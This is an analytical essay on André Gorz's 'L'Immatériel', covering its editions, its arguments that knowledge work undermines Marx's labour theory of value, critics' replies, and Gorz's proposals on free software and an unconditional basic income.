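# André Gorz's "L'Immatériel": knowledge, value and the crisis of capitalism

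## Gorz's book and the ideas it starts from

André Gorz (1923–2007) was an Austrian-born French social philosopher and journalist who wrote for half a century about work and how people might free themselves from it. His last full-length theoretical book, *L'immatériel* (2003), examines what happens to capitalism when knowledge replaces labour as the main productive force. Gorz claims that working time is then no longer a usable measure of what goods are worth, that firms can profit from knowledge only by restricting access to it, and that an economy built this way is in a crisis it cannot resolve. He sees the beginnings of another economy in free software and in the demand for an unconditional income. The book ends with a chapter on artificial intelligence and artificial life.

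Gorz grew up in Vienna as Gerhart Hirsch. According to *André Gorz and self-limitation* (Lee, 2026), his Jewish father changed the family name to Horst in 1930, hoping to shield them from antisemitism. The son took refuge in Switzerland in 1939, trained as a chemical engineer, and moved in 1949 to Paris, where he became a journalist and got to know Jean-Paul Sartre. From Sartre he took the view that circumstances always condition human freedom but never abolish it, so that a person is never finished and has to make himself. He then interpreted Marx in light of this view. According to *Travail et subjectivité chez André Gorz* (Gollain, 2020), he held that people produce both their world and themselves by working, and that under capitalism their own powers dominate them in the form of wage labour. The phrase "production of the self", central to the first chapter of *L'immatériel*, comes from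 these ideas, though it sounds like management jargon to readers who don't know its origin.

### The editions

Galilée published the French original of *L'Immatériel* in 2003. The Heinrich Böll Foundation traces the book's ideas to an earlier essay that Gorz published in German, "What Knowledge? What Society?". For Jadja Wolf's German translation, *Wissen, Wert und Kapital* (2004), Gorz revised and enlarged the text and wrote a preface dated July 2004. He added passages to the first chapter and gave the third a blunter title, changing its question from whether we are heading towards a society of intelligence to whether we are heading towards a communism of knowledge. The Russian translation, *Нематериальное* (2010), includes these changes at his request.

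Chris Turner's English translation, *The Immaterial*, came out in 2010. A review of it, *Is capitalism dying out?*, points out that Gorz wrote the book five years before the 2008 financial crisis. The publisher's description (Seagull Books, 2017) does not specify whether Turner translated the original or the revised text.

Gallimard's 2026 Folio-Essais edition is what Lee calls the "revised, expanded version", published twenty years after Gorz completed it. Harribey (2026), in *Gorz contre lui-même ?*, a long and mostly critical review by a French economist, reports that the editors worked from Gorz's archive and added two appendices, an interview from 2004 and an essay from 2007. The opening has changed considerably. In 2003 Gorz began with a transition, observing that several modes of production now exist side by side. The 2026 edition begins with the claim that the information revolution,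 by making knowledge the main productive force, has thrown the basic categories of political economy into crisis. Almost the same sentence opens the preface of July 2004, which also contains a counterpart to a phrase about market value tending to zero that Harribey quotes from a few pages into the new edition. So the 2026 edition very probably starts with that preface and reaches the old first chapter some ten pages later.

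### Value, wealth and a passage in Marx

Suppose a competent joiner with ordinary tools needs three hours to make a chair. In Marx's theory those three hours, the socially necessary labour time, determine the chair's exchange value. Leaving wood and tools aside, the chair should trade for anything else that takes three hours to make, and its price expresses that ratio in money. A clumsy joiner who takes six hours gets no more for his chair. If a new lathe comes into general use and halves the time, a joiner makes eight chairs in a twelve-hour day instead of four. Wealth, in the sense of useful things, has doubled, but the day's output still contains twelve hours of labour, so each chair has lost half its exchange value. Profit comes out of the same twelve hours. In Marx's own teaching example, which Harribey recalls, the wage covers six of them and the employer keeps the product of the other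 six as surplus value.

Some wealth has no exchange value. Sobel (2021), in *Le dernier Gorz et la critique de la valeur*, defines wealth as everything useful, whether it comes from labour or from nature. In the 2003 text, Gorz gives sunshine and rain as examples, and also a cultural heritage, which nobody can divide up or exchange. He writes there that economic value measures only how much a thing is worth and leaves open what it is worth. As Harribey rightly points out, David Ricardo had already distinguished wealth from value. Gorz adds the claim that the two are now separating permanently.

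He based that claim on the *Grundrisse*, the notebooks Marx filled in 1857 and 1858. Flipo writes in *André Gorz, de l'existentialisme au salut par les TIC* that these notebooks and information technology together brought Gorz back to Marxism from 1983 on. The relevant passage extends the lathe example as far as it will go. As industry puts more science into its machinery, wealth depends less on the hours people work and more, in the words Gorz quotes in 2003, on "the general level of science and the progress of technology". Production still needs direct labour, but that labour becomes minor compared with general scientific activity, and Marx concludes that labour time must then cease to be the measure of wealth.

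Marx adds that free time lets people develop their abilities, which in turn raises the productivity of labour. Free time can therefore be regarded as the production of fixed capital. That term normally covers machines and buildings, but here the fixed capital is "man himself". Gorz concludes that the idea of "human capital", which he found throughout the management literature of his day, was already in Marx.

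Gorz also notices that Marx keeps changing his terms, writing variously of science, general social knowledge, a "general intellect", the powers of the human brain and even artistic education. Gorz finds the same looseness in contemporary talk of a "knowledge economy". This looseness obscures the question of whether the important knowledge is in machines and manuals or in people.

### Grammar and speech

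Gorz's answer depends on a distinction that is easier to make in French than in English. *Connaissance* is formal knowledge, such as a formula or a program, that someone has written down and detached from any particular person. *Savoir* is lived know-how, which a person acquires by doing and cannot hand over. His example is language. Knowing the rules of grammar differs from being able to speak, and in the 2003 text he adds that a speaker has to stop relating to the language as an object of knowledge. Know-how is experience that has become habit. On this account, people have fully learnt something when they have forgotten that they ever had to learn it. The same is true of sports, manual skills, the arts and the unwritten rules of dealing with other people.

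Gorz thinks it is much easier to move between the two kinds of knowledge in one direction than in the other. Somebody who speaks a language can easily learn its grammar by asking how it works, but somebody who starts from the grammar will not be able to speak. This is an exaggeration, since plenty of adults learn a foreign language partly through its rules. But he needs only the weaker claim that knowing the rules is never enough to speak a language, and that the rest comes only with practice.

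The distinction has economic consequences. Formal knowledge can be separated from the person who produced it, so, as Gorz writes in the 2004 preface, anyone can copy it on a computer at almost no cost. Know-how stays in the person, so a firm can hire it but never own it. Harribey rejects the claim about formal knowledge. He argues that knowledge is productive only as long as workers carry it, and that Gorz's whole case about value rests on the mistaken premise that it can be separated from them. A program that keeps running after its author has left the firm seems to be a counterexample, though Harribey can reply that somebody still has to maintain and use it. Gorz himself strongly emphasizes the dependence on people when he discusses work.

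### From information flows to the one-person business

Gorz's account of "immaterial labour" starts with factory work. Once computers run the machines, the worker's job becomes managing a continuous flow of information. Nobody can fully specify this job in advance, because it consists largely of spotting problems, dealing with the unexpected and communicating with others on the line. Gorz draws on the French researcher Pierre Veltz, who held that performance depends on the quality of these communications and no longer on the sum of individual efforts. Because the method cannot be written down, managers cannot order workers to follow it. They can only demand that workers put themselves into the task, which is called "motivation".

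Firms therefore prescribe goals and leave people to work out how to reach them. Gorz first cites Norbert Bensel, head of personnel at the carmaker Daimler-Chrysler, who told a congress in Berlin in May 2001 that employees were part of the company's capital and that their motivation, know-how and attention to customers were the raw material of its services. As Gorz quotes him in 2003, the firm will no longer assess work by hours of attendance, only by goals reached and the quality of results. In the Russian version of the revised text, results replace attendance "more and more often", a milder claim that is easier to believe. In both versions a personnel director is describing how he would like to run things, so the quotation is better evidence of what large firms had begun to ask for than of what they could or could not measure.

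The second case is Volkswagen. By Gorz's account, management offered to keep a new plant with 5,000 workers in the country if the union agreed to exempt it from the company's collective agreement, which set an average week of 28.8 hours. The new workers would have no set hours and would get 5,000 marks (about 2,500 euros) a month for a fixed volume of production, with less pay if they fell short and a bonus if they exceeded it. The union accepted in autumn 2002, and Gorz took this as the beginning of the end for collective agreements. The case is a good example of management by objectives but an odd example of labour that escapes measurement, since cars are easy to count and pay for a given output resembles piecework. The contract set no hours because the firm had shifted the risk of a slow month onto its workers.

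Gorz next explains where workers get the abilities that firms now want. Older industry, he writes, first had to strip workers of the skills and habits of everyday life so that they would carry out small, timed operations as regularly as an automaton. Newer firms need these skills and habits. Their employees learnt to improvise and cooperate in team sports, music, theatre and arguments with friends, and they bring all of it to work. Gorz calls this the production of the self. People develop their own capacities on the basis of a common culture, and nobody can do it for them or force them to. Firms get the benefit for free. In the revised text, Gorz adds a passage that classes such common know-how among "positive externalities", benefits that arise from people's dealings with one another and that no company can plan or buy.

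A wage contract keeps a firm from using this resource fully, because it obliges the employee to do a limited job and gives the firm no claim on the rest of the employee's life. Gifted employees save some of their ability for work of their own, as when journalists write books, commercial artists paint and programmers show what they can do as hackers. Gorz concludes that the way round this obstacle is to abolish the difference between worker and firm. Each person becomes a one-person business, treating their abilities as capital, paying for their own training and insurance, and selling their services by the job. Large companies keep a small permanent core of staff. Gorz expected outside workers of various kinds to make up 90 per cent of the personnel of the hundred largest American firms, but he gives no source for this figure. He presents all this as the neoliberal vision of work, and writes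 that most of the supposedly independent workers depend on one or a few big customers and swing between overwork and unemployment.

Gorz concedes in 2003 that material labour remains indispensable and even predominates in quantity, but he claims that immaterial labour has become the heart of value creation. His evidence, two company cases and some management literature, cannot establish this. Harribey objects to the term "immaterial labour" itself. He argues that a service may be immaterial, but the work of providing it always takes physical and mental energy, and that Gorz confuses the activity with its result. Harribey is right, but his objection only slightly weakens Gorz's argument. Gorz could give up the term and still argue that an hour of such work is not a standard unit, because one person's hour of judgement or care does not equal another's.

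### Cognitive capitalism: a new stage or a crisis

Much of this vocabulary came from a circle of French and Italian writers who held that capitalism now profits mainly from knowledge and cooperation, and who called the result cognitive capitalism. The circle grew out of *operaismo*, an Italian Marxist current of the 1960s which taught that workers' insubordination drives capitalism to change its technology and organisation. Gollain shows that Gorz had close ties to the Italian left from that time on and later read the circle's journals, including *Multitudes*. He had already formed part of this idea by 1964, when he wrote in a book that people produce themselves while producing a world, and that they do so in cafés and theatres as much as at work.

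Gorz cites the philosopher Maurizio Lazzarato, who had written on immaterial labour in 1992, for the point that firms now prescribe the worker's subjectivity. The economist Yann Moulier-Boutang supplied the phrase "second-degree exploitation" for the way firms draw on what people have made of themselves outside work. The Russian edition of Gorz's book includes as an appendix "Cognitive capitalism: déjà vu", an essay by a third member of the school, the Italian economist Enzo Rullani. Gorz grants in the 2004 preface that cognitive capitalism is partly familiar, since knowledge has served as capital for as long as industrial capitalism has existed, in the form of "dead knowledge" built into machines. The novelty, for him, is that software has freed formal knowledge from any particular machine.

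Gorz disagreed with part of the school's thinking. Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri, as he read them, thought that people who work with shared knowledge could turn directly into a political counter-power, and he did not believe it. The autonomy that a firm grants its staff serves the firm's ends, and in his view people become free only through a culture of criticism and revolt, which technology cannot produce by itself. Sartre's influence again keeps him from treating the new kind of work as a liberation already under way.

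The other disagreement, which is central to the book, is over whether cognitive capitalism is a new phase of capitalism. Camargo (2020), in *Capitalism and Utopia in the Social Theory of André Gorz*, presents it as the phase that follows industrial capitalism and reads Gorz that way. The opening page of the 2003 edition lends this some support, since Gorz writes there of a "postmodern capitalism" that is taking over from the modern kind. But he did not think it could last as a system. In a sentence that Harribey quotes from the 2026 edition, he writes that cognitive capitalism "is not a capitalism in crisis, it is the crisis of capitalism". A new phase would need a way to turn its main productive force, knowledge, into exchange value, and Gorz held that knowledge by its nature resists this.

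## The argument that knowledge undermines value

Gorz gives three reasons why knowledge resists conversion into exchange value, but he moves between them so quickly that they read like a single argument. The measurement argument is that knowledge work is too varied to count in hours. The copying argument is that copies of knowledge cost almost nothing, so knowledge has a price only where somebody restricts access to it. The labour-saving argument is that software saves far more labour than it takes to write, so the total amount of value shrinks. These arguments rest on different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject another.

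### Measuring knowledge work

Gorz begins with the abilities that knowledge work requires, such as judgement, intuition, taste and the capacity to cope with the unforeseen. People use them in activities as different as mathematical calculation and persuading a customer, and in his view no common unit can measure them all. Socially necessary labour time therefore becomes uncertain, which makes exchange value and surplus value uncertain too.

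Gorz's evidence is staff appraisal. He writes that employers set targets calculated to the second while demanding a quality of communication that the targets do not cover. This is good evidence that firms measure such work badly, but they evidently still measure it. Gorz himself relies on such a measure later in the chapter, when he explains that manufacturers who lease out their products and employ people to service them can standardise these services so far that the rate of surplus value is much higher than in material production. He could not compare the two rates if service work had no measure.

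Harribey answers that nobody ever measured value in advance, and that Marx's twelve-hour day is only a teaching device. In his view, surplus value appears across a whole economy only in money, after the goods have sold, whatever kind of work went into them. Gorz had met a similar objection from Jean-Marie Vincent, the Marxist theorist who introduced him to the *Grundrisse*. In *Dialogue avec André Gorz*, Gorz and Vincent (2001) agree that value controls people's lives more than ever, since employers constantly grade their staff. Vincent takes this as proof that the law of value still holds. Gorz replies that the grading hides the fact that measurement has broken down, that its results are arbitrary, and that Marx's theory of exploitation requires quantities because it divides the day into necessary and surplus labour.

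Gorz is right on the last point. If sale is the only measure, then every price confirms the theory, including one that owes more to a monopoly than to anyone's work. Harribey holds that monopolists capture value that other people produced, so he needs some measure of labour besides price to identify when this happens. But this supports only the modest conclusion that knowledge work worsens a difficulty Marx's theory already had. Marx allowed that an hour of skilled work counts as several hours of simple work, but he had no good procedure for finding out how many.

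The French economist Michel Husson raised a different problem, about the *Grundrisse* passage on which the whole discussion depends. In *¿Hemos entrado en el “capitalismo cognitivo”?*, Husson (2003) argues that Marx describes a contradiction in which capital continues to measure wealth in labour time even when wealth hardly depends on it. Free time becomes the measure only after workers have taken control of their surplus labour. Husson aimed this objection at the cognitive-capitalism school and said he fully shared Gorz's position, because Gorz also treated cognitive capitalism as a contradiction. But the objection applies equally to the measurement argument, which holds that labour time has already stopped determining exchange value under capitalism.

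### Costly originals and free copies

Gorz takes the copying argument from Enzo Rullani. The cost of producing a piece of knowledge for the first time is high and unpredictable, while the cost of reproducing it tends towards zero and is unrelated to the original outlay. The knowledge's exchange value therefore depends entirely on somebody's power to limit its spread, through patents, copyright, licences, contracts or a dominant market position. This artificial scarcity is temporary, because competitors sooner or later imitate or reinvent the knowledge. Gorz concedes that all of this predates computers. Around 1880, when Carl Duisberg organised research at Bayer on industrial lines, the firm could already make unlimited numbers of pills very cheaply once it had found the active ingredient.

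Mainstream economists accept the premises of this argument, which does not depend on Marx or on whether anyone can count hours of judgement, but they draw a very different conclusion. In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), the American economist Paul Romer treats an idea as a good that any number of people can use at once. In his model, researchers produce designs for new machines. A firm buys the patent on a design, becomes the only maker of that machine and sells it above production cost, and the margin pays for the research. The patent covers only making the machine, so other researchers can study the design. Each new idea therefore makes later research more productive, and a constant research effort can keep output growing indefinitely.

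So in Romer's model, artificial scarcity pays for new ideas, and the free sharing that Gorz expected to break capitalism keeps it growing. This seriously weakens his argument that free copies lead to a crisis of capitalism. It weakens his claim about value less, since Romer measures the quantity of goods, which can rise for ever while the labour in each of them falls. The model also assumes that everyone has work and that households spend or invest whatever they earn, so it rules out a shortage of wages. The economist Carlo Vercellone, another member of the cognitive-capitalism school, objects that growth theories of this type claim to hold for all times and places and leave out social relations. This is a fair criticism of how the model treats unemployment, but it gives no reason to think that patents will stop paying for research.

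### Software that saves more than it costs

The labour-saving argument is the most ambitious. Software can run machines and coordinate whole systems of production, so it replaces living labour with labour stored in it. Since each further copy costs next to nothing, Gorz concludes that software "destroys immensely more 'value' than it serves to create". As products contain less labour, their exchange value falls, and eventually the money value of total output and the volume of profit fall too. Firms also pay out less in wages, so they have to sell a growing mass of goods to people with less to spend. In *Antiéconomie*, Schandl quotes a sentence from the German edition in which Gorz asks how a society based on commodities can survive under these conditions.

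An invented example shows what the argument involves. A program takes 10,000 hours to write, and 1,000 firms use it, each saving 500 hours of work. Each copy then embodies 10 hours. Together the firms save 500,000 hours, or 490,000 after subtracting the work of writing the program. If the owner could charge only for the labour in a copy, the price would be the equivalent of 10 hours, and the buyers would keep nearly the whole saving. But the owner has a copyright and can charge anything up to 500. At a price equivalent to 300 hours, the saving divides like this:

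| | Per copy (hours) | 1,000 copies (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing the program | 10 | 10,000 |
| Monopoly rent to the owner | 290 | 290,000 |
| Buyers' gain | 200 | 200,000 |
| Total labour saved | 500 | 500,000 |

The copying argument concerns the rent of 290,000 hours, which would disappear if anyone could copy the program. The labour-saving argument concerns the 490,000 hours of work that these firms no longer need.

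Every figure in the table is a number of hours. If knowledge work has no measure at all, nobody can say that a program saves more labour than it takes to produce, and Gorz has to give up either the measurement argument or the labour-saving argument. He can keep both if he claims only that knowledge work is hard to measure. Much of the work that programs replace is routine and easy to count, so the uncertainty lies mostly in the 10,000 hours spent writing the program. If each of those counts as five hours of simple labour, the program requires 50,000 hours, which is still only a tenth of what it saves. It would require more labour than it saves only if one programmer's hour counted as more than fifty ordinary ones. But Gorz cannot also claim that labour time no longer governs value, because the labour-saving argument depends on value falling when labour does. Sobel notices a related confusion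 in Gorz, who sometimes argues from the labour embodied in a product, which Sobel finds contestable, and sometimes from the norms that capital imposes on work.

Harribey accepts that the value of each unit tends towards zero but sees nothing new in it. A factory spreads the cost of a machine over everything the machine makes, and a software firm spreads the cost of writing a program over the copies. With a million copies instead of a thousand, each would embody 36 seconds of labour, but the rule connecting value with labour would not change. He is right, and this refutes Gorz's statement that the law of value is obsolete. But the labour-saving argument is stronger without that statement, because falling value threatens an economy that runs on profit only if labour still determines value.

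The example leaves out what happens to the people whose 490,000 hours the firms no longer need. If they find other paid work, total labour does not fall, and neither does total value in Marx's sense. The labour-saving argument therefore depends on whether they find such work, and the evidence is mostly against Gorz. Harribey points out that the number of wage earners worldwide is growing and that labour productivity is hardly rising any more. The review *Is capitalism dying out?* likewise found that wage labour was becoming the normal condition of most working people. Husson had already observed that Europe gained about ten million jobs between 1997 and 2001, while theorists were announcing the end of work, and that most new jobs were low-skilled ones in shops and personal services.

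In his dialogue with Vincent, Gorz cites a World Bank forecast that the global labour force would grow from 2,550 million to 3,700 million by 2025, and says it seems improbable that the proportion of wage earners could rise. Even at a constant proportion, their number would grow by almost half, so the forecast already implied Harribey's point about numbers. The proportion is the better test, but it has also risen, contrary to what Gorz expected. By the International Labour Organization's estimates, employees made up less than half of the world's workers in the 1990s and slightly more than half by the early 2020s.

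Gorz could reply that not every hour of work adds the same value. A clumsy joiner gets no more for a chair because it took him longer to make, and a worker with outdated equipment likewise adds less value per hour than one with modern equipment. Employment could therefore rise while value fell. This reply is consistent with Marx, but it makes the prediction very hard to test, and the burden of proof is on whoever predicts a crisis.

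### How firms charge for knowledge

If free copying threatens profits, firms have to obstruct it. Gorz takes most of his account of how they do so from *The Age of Access* (2000) by the American writer Jeremy Rifkin. Firms use patents and trade secrets, but these rarely suffice, and keeping a monopoly often costs more than producing the knowledge did. According to Gorz's figures, Microsoft spent about a third of its revenue on advertising and marketing and another third on developing and producing its software, and kept roughly a third as profit.

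A brand gives a product a symbolic value that no rival can match, as a signature does for a painting. Nike owned no factories and forced the subcontractors who made its goods to accept very low prices. Gorz credits it with gains of 4 billion dollars a year in the United States alone, a figure that must refer to sales, not profit. Because tastes change, a firm has to keep renewing its brand, and for fashion goods advertising and marketing can take more than 40 per cent of revenue. Gorz adds that advertising also produces customers, by getting people to base their idea of themselves on what they buy.

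Franchising separates knowledge from its use. The parent company owns a recipe, a method and a name, and other businesses pay royalties to use them. These royalties can come to several times what the knowledge cost. Under a leasing contract, the manufacturer still owns the machine and stays in contact with the user, to whom it can sell services and newer models. A firm can also charge for knowledge it doesn't own if it controls access to it, for instance through the internet connection. Gorz compares this to natural wealth, which an owner can charge for by fencing off access.

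Gorz calls all these incomes monopoly rents, and Harribey asks why they should be so large if value is vanishing. In the example, people worked 10,000 hours on the program, and its owner receives the equivalent of 300,000. On Marx's theory, the other 290,000 can only come from value that workers produce elsewhere. Harribey rightly concludes that rent presupposes the production of value. This rules out Gorz's looser claim that knowledge itself becomes the main source of value and profit. Gorz's account of rents can still hold, since monopolists may well take a growing share of a total that stagnates or shrinks, and he says himself that firms pursue rents more obsessively as profits from labour decline. Vercellone (2021), in *De l'ouvrier masse au travail cognitif*, similarly describes profit turning into rent as the other side of the crisis of the law of value, and speaks of a shift from "vampire"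 to "parasite" capitalism. The image fits Harribey's point at least as well, since a parasite needs a living host.

### The crash that began in 2000

Gorz wrote the book soon after technology shares collapsed, and he gives two explanations of the collapse without separating them. One draws on the measurement argument. By 1999, buildings and machines accounted for only a third of the stock-market value of American industry, and the rest was "intangible". Gorz remarks that because intangible assets have no measurable value, their price could never look too high. He took the collapse as proof of how hard it is to put a money value on things that nobody can measure, divide or exchange, and therefore how hard it is to make knowledge function as capital.

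Husson read the same crash as evidence that capitalism had failed to escape the law of value. Elsewhere he describes the boom as reviving the old fantasy that people can get rich in their sleep because finance creates value on its own. The crash is compatible with both readings, so it is weak evidence for either. Victorian investors ruined themselves on railways, which were tangible assets, and Microsoft stayed very profitable after 2000 from copyrighted software.

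The other explanation, which fits the labour-saving argument, is better. In the 1990s firms used computers to cut staff and costs. The share of wages in national income fell and profits rose, but because household purchasing power was stagnant, there was little worth investing in, and the spare money went into loans and shares. The Dow Jones index, which had taken thirty years to climb from 1,000 to 4,000, reached 11,000 in July 1999. The better-off third of American households borrowed against their shares and spent the money, which for a while made up for the missing wages.

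Gorz expected a long and deep slump to follow unless governments issued a special currency for consumption, but the American recession of 2001 lasted only eight months. However, he had also described banks lending indebted households the money to pay their interest, and in 2008 a household debt crisis brought on a deep slump. This supports his view that demand had come to depend on credit. It does not show that software was the reason, since weak unions or competition from low-wage countries could have held wages down just as well.

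### Value criticism and the free subject

After the book came out, Gorz relied more and more on the labour-saving argument. He found support for it in value criticism, a German Marxist current that holds that capitalism destroys its own basis by eliminating labour. He had quoted its best-known writer, Robert Kurz, on advertising in 2003. Sobel reports that in 2005 Gorz read Kurz's book on world capital, which gave him a macroeconomic theory he had lacked, in which speculative bubbles keep the system alive as its real basis shrinks. Schandl quotes a letter from July 2007, two months before Gorz's death, in which Gorz regrets having discovered the current "far too late".

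This turn supplies the best reply to his critics. Value critics think that labour still determines value, but that capital keeps dispensing with labour anyway. If Gorz had argued this consistently, he could have accepted Harribey's points about cost-spreading and the origin of rents, and dropped the strong version of the measurement argument. He would still have had to show that total labour is falling. He had also held since 1983 that capitalism might survive its own death as a mere system of power over people's lives, so it is hard to say what observation would have changed his mind.

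Sobel thinks the alliance rests on a misunderstanding. For value critics, the only real agent in capitalist society is capital, meaning value that goes on increasing itself. They see owners and workers as filling roles set by the system, even when workers strike for higher wages. Value critics admit that they do not know who could then change anything. Gorz never gave up Sartre's idea of freedom. His last writings describe a social "megamachine" that acts through individuals, but he adds that autonomous subjects appear in its gaps and failures. Sobel argues that value criticism does not allow for such gaps.

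He is right about the philosophy, but the economic argument can hold despite the conflict. Programmers and managers, each acting freely and for their own reasons, might together reduce the amount of labour that capitalism needs. This claim is about their combined effect, so its truth doesn't depend on whether any of them could have acted differently. The conflict becomes serious when Gorz turns from the crisis to the way out of it, because somebody has to build the other economy, and he thought that the people who write free software had already started.

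## Free software, basic income and the way out of capitalism

Free software is software that anyone may use, study, change and pass on. The best-known example is Linux, the core of an operating system. The Finnish student Linus Torvalds started it in 1991, and thousands of programmers have since extended it. Free software interested Gorz because software is a means of production. Capitalists used to command labour partly because they owned machines that workers could neither buy nor copy. But a program can belong to all its users at once, and Gorz argued in 2003 that it becomes more efficient and more useful when they share it. Programmers who share code can find each other's mistakes, and they don't have to take turns using it as joiners do with a shared lathe.

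These programmers also coordinate their work without selling anything or taking orders. Gorz draws his picture of them largely from *The Hacker Ethic* by the Finnish philosopher Pekka Himanen, who uses "hacker" to mean an enthusiastic programmer, not a criminal. Himanen says hackers work out of passion and for the esteem of their peers, which they earn by contributing something good for everyone to share. Stefan Merten, who founded a website called Oekonux about the possibility of an economy beyond labour, money and exchange, adds that nobody has to give in order to receive, since people contribute what they like and take what they need. Gorz saw this as wealth in Marx's sense, the development of people's abilities as an end in itself.

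Harribey doubts that such cooperation could organise a society. He argues that if hackers only judge one another as individuals, nothing regulates production collectively. Here he underestimates Linux, whose maintainers review proposed changes and reject many of them. But they decide only what goes into Linux, not how many people should write software and how many should nurse the sick. Gorz answers that people would settle such questions by permanent consultation, but he never explains how.

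Gorz called free software "actually existing anarcho-communism", a phrase he took from the British media theorist Richard Barbrook, to stress that he was describing a practice and not a utopia. Barbrook was more cautious, and thought that gifts and commerce on the internet depended on each other even as they conflicted. Gorz soon became more cautious too. In a 2004 interview, available in Italian as Gorz (2017), he says that under present conditions free software brings only a symbolic emancipation from capital. He describes American firms that build company towns with crèches, sports and art classes, where staff get the hacker's pleasure in free cooperation but the firm keeps the product.

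Gorz therefore did not expect programmers to change society alone. He writes that revolutions come from an alliance between the most oppressed and the people most aware of their own alienation. He found signs of such an alliance in a 1999 book by the German social democrat Peter Glotz, who estimated that a third of the American population belonged to a new post-industrial proletariat. It included many graduates in jobs that needed no degree, and growing numbers of people who had chosen free time over more money. Gorz adds that even successful programmers often burn out by 35 and want a different life. But a programmer who gives up part of a good salary has different interests from a cleaner who cannot find enough hours. An alliance between them needed a common demand, which for Gorz was a guaranteed income.

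### Two ideas of an existence income

Gorz had once opposed an unconditional income. In a posthumous critique, *Salariat ou revenu d'existence ?*, the French sociologist Castel (2013) recalls that in 1994 Gorz still tied a sufficient income to the right and duty to do a certain amount of paid work over a lifetime. Castel thinks Gorz changed his mind because he despaired of the future of employment. Allegri (2017), in *Reddito di esistenza oltre la società del lavoro salariato*, gives more weight to Gorz's long correspondence with the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, the leading theorist of basic income. Gorz's own explanation, in the 2007 essay *Theorizing deliverance from the labour- and commodity-centred society* (English version 2012), was that production had come to depend on abilities that people take years to develop, mostly in their own time, while employers paid only for the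 hours of direct work.

This reasoning suggests that the income should be a wage that everybody earns simply by living in society. Antonio Negri and Carlo Vercellone defended versions of this view. Fumagalli (2017), in *Basic income, general intellect and immediate productive work*, describes basic income in their tradition as recognition of productive labour that society fails to count.

Gorz thought it was a trap to treat a basic income as pay for the invisible work that makes visible work more productive, because whoever pays for work may demand that people do it well. Employers and governments could then insist that people use their free time to become more employable. He mentions Denis Kessler, vice-president of the French employers' association, who said on television that he was surprised the economy should fund degrees in philosophy and sociology when firms were short of employable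 staff. Britain replaced unemployment benefit with a jobseeker's allowance in 1996, and Gorz writes that Blair-style welfare policy made looking for work the job of the unemployed.

Gorz wanted a basic income that required nothing in return and was not payment for any activity. It was meant to give people time for activities that produce nothing saleable, such as raising children, making music or writing free software. It had to be unconditional, because otherwise officials would check whether recipients were doing enough voluntary work, and volunteering would become compulsory for the unemployed. It also had to be enough to live on, since a smaller sum would act as a hidden subsidy to employers, who could pay less and still find staff.

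The two conceptions are closer than Gorz admits. He also defends the income by arguing that everyone contributes to social wealth in ways nobody can measure, and that the income distributes part of what people have produced together. This is still an argument from contribution, but it treats the income as a share in a common product rather than a wage for a particular service. The difference matters politically because a share, unlike a wage, gives officials no service to audit.

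### Who would pay for it?

Castel objects first to the cost. He argues that a sufficient income would have to roughly equal the minimum wage, and that France was struggling to find 2 billion euros for a benefit worth less than half that wage. His estimate of "tens or hundreds of billions" is, if anything, too low. In 2013 the net minimum wage was about 1,120 euros a month, and paying it to some 50 million adults would have taken around 670 billion euros a year, close to a third of French output. Taxes would have recovered part of this, and the income would have replaced some existing benefits, but the remaining cost would still have been very large.

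Castel also objects that the income would break the link between work and social protection. In the century before 1970, workers won pensions, insurance and legal rights because they were workers, and these gave them a recognised place in society. Without such rights, he fears, employers could draw cheaply on a reserve of people living on a meagre allowance. Gorz feared the same thing, which is why he insisted on a sufficient income, so their disagreement on this point is about the cost. The point about recognition is harder to answer, because an income does not give people the public standing that work can. Castel quotes Gorz's own observation from 1994 that wage labour, however unpleasant, had freed women and the children of peasants from small communities where their work had no such standing.

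Harribey objects on more theoretical grounds that a money income is a claim on goods, so society must first have recognised some production as worth paying for, through sale or a political decision. He asks where the money would come from if free activities with no monetary equivalent replaced paid ones. Gorz wanted to shrink the market sphere, and governments can tax whatever remains of it. But the more the income succeeds in drawing people out of paid work, the smaller the tax base that funds it becomes.

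Gorz responded by abandoning taxation as a way to fund a basic income. In the 2007 essay he argues that if production grows while wages shrink, governments cannot keep raising more tax from wages and consumption. They would need a separate consumption currency like the one the French economist and politician Jacques Duboin had proposed. *Édito* (*EcoRev'*, 2017) explains that Gorz's income would use a new type of money, rather than taxes or contributions, to distribute the wealth produced.

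Suppose a factory makes 1,000 lamps and society sets their price at 20 units each. The authorities issue 20,000 units to the public, and each unit disappears when somebody spends it. Buying power then always matches output, however little labour goes into the lamps. This answers Harribey in principle, because setting the price is a political decision of the kind he accepts. It also removes Castel's problem of finding the tax revenue.

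But the scheme has serious difficulties, and Gorz pointed out several of them himself. Consumers, entrepreneurs and government have to fix every price before the goods go on sale, through what he calls a "citizen contract". If 300 of the lamps turn out to be ugly and go unsold, the 6,000 units meant for them push up demand for other things. The factory cannot buy metal with money that is cancelled when customers spend it, so a planner has to allocate the metal too. Gorz concedes that an income based on newly created money would require a Soviet-type economy with planning in physical quantities. He also thought Duboin's model kept buyers and sellers apart, and that an individual income could hinder cooperative production. He still supported the demand for an income, but as a way of showing that people's right to live need not depend on selling their labour. By the end of his life he no longer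 regarded the currency as a solution, and it cannot serve as a reply to his critics.

### An essay in two versions

Gorz's last statement on the subject appeared in *EcoRev'* in autumn 2007, around the time of his death. In his introduction to the English translation, which the P2P Foundation reproduces in *Exit from Capitalism has Already Begun*, Chris Turner traces the text's ideas partly to Robert Kurz and to Moishe Postone, another critic of labour-based value. Allegri notes that Gorz was revising the text until a few days before he died. This may explain why the French version dated September 2007 differs from the longer English one, which Bollier (2015) quotes at length in *Is the Exit from Capitalism Ahead?*

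Both versions begin with an internal limit to capitalism. In the English text, Gorz presents it as a paradox in which the more productivity rises, the more it must keep rising to prevent profits from falling. He is more explicit in the French text, *La sortie du capitalisme a déjà commencé*, where he argues that each worker has to produce more surplus value as firms employ fewer people. If 100 workers each provide six hours of surplus labour in a twelve-hour day, they provide 600 hours in all. If automation reduces them to 60, each must provide ten hours to keep the total unchanged. At 50, each would have to work the whole day unpaid. The arithmetic is sound, but like the labour-saving argument, it applies to a whole economy only if total employment falls, which has not happened.

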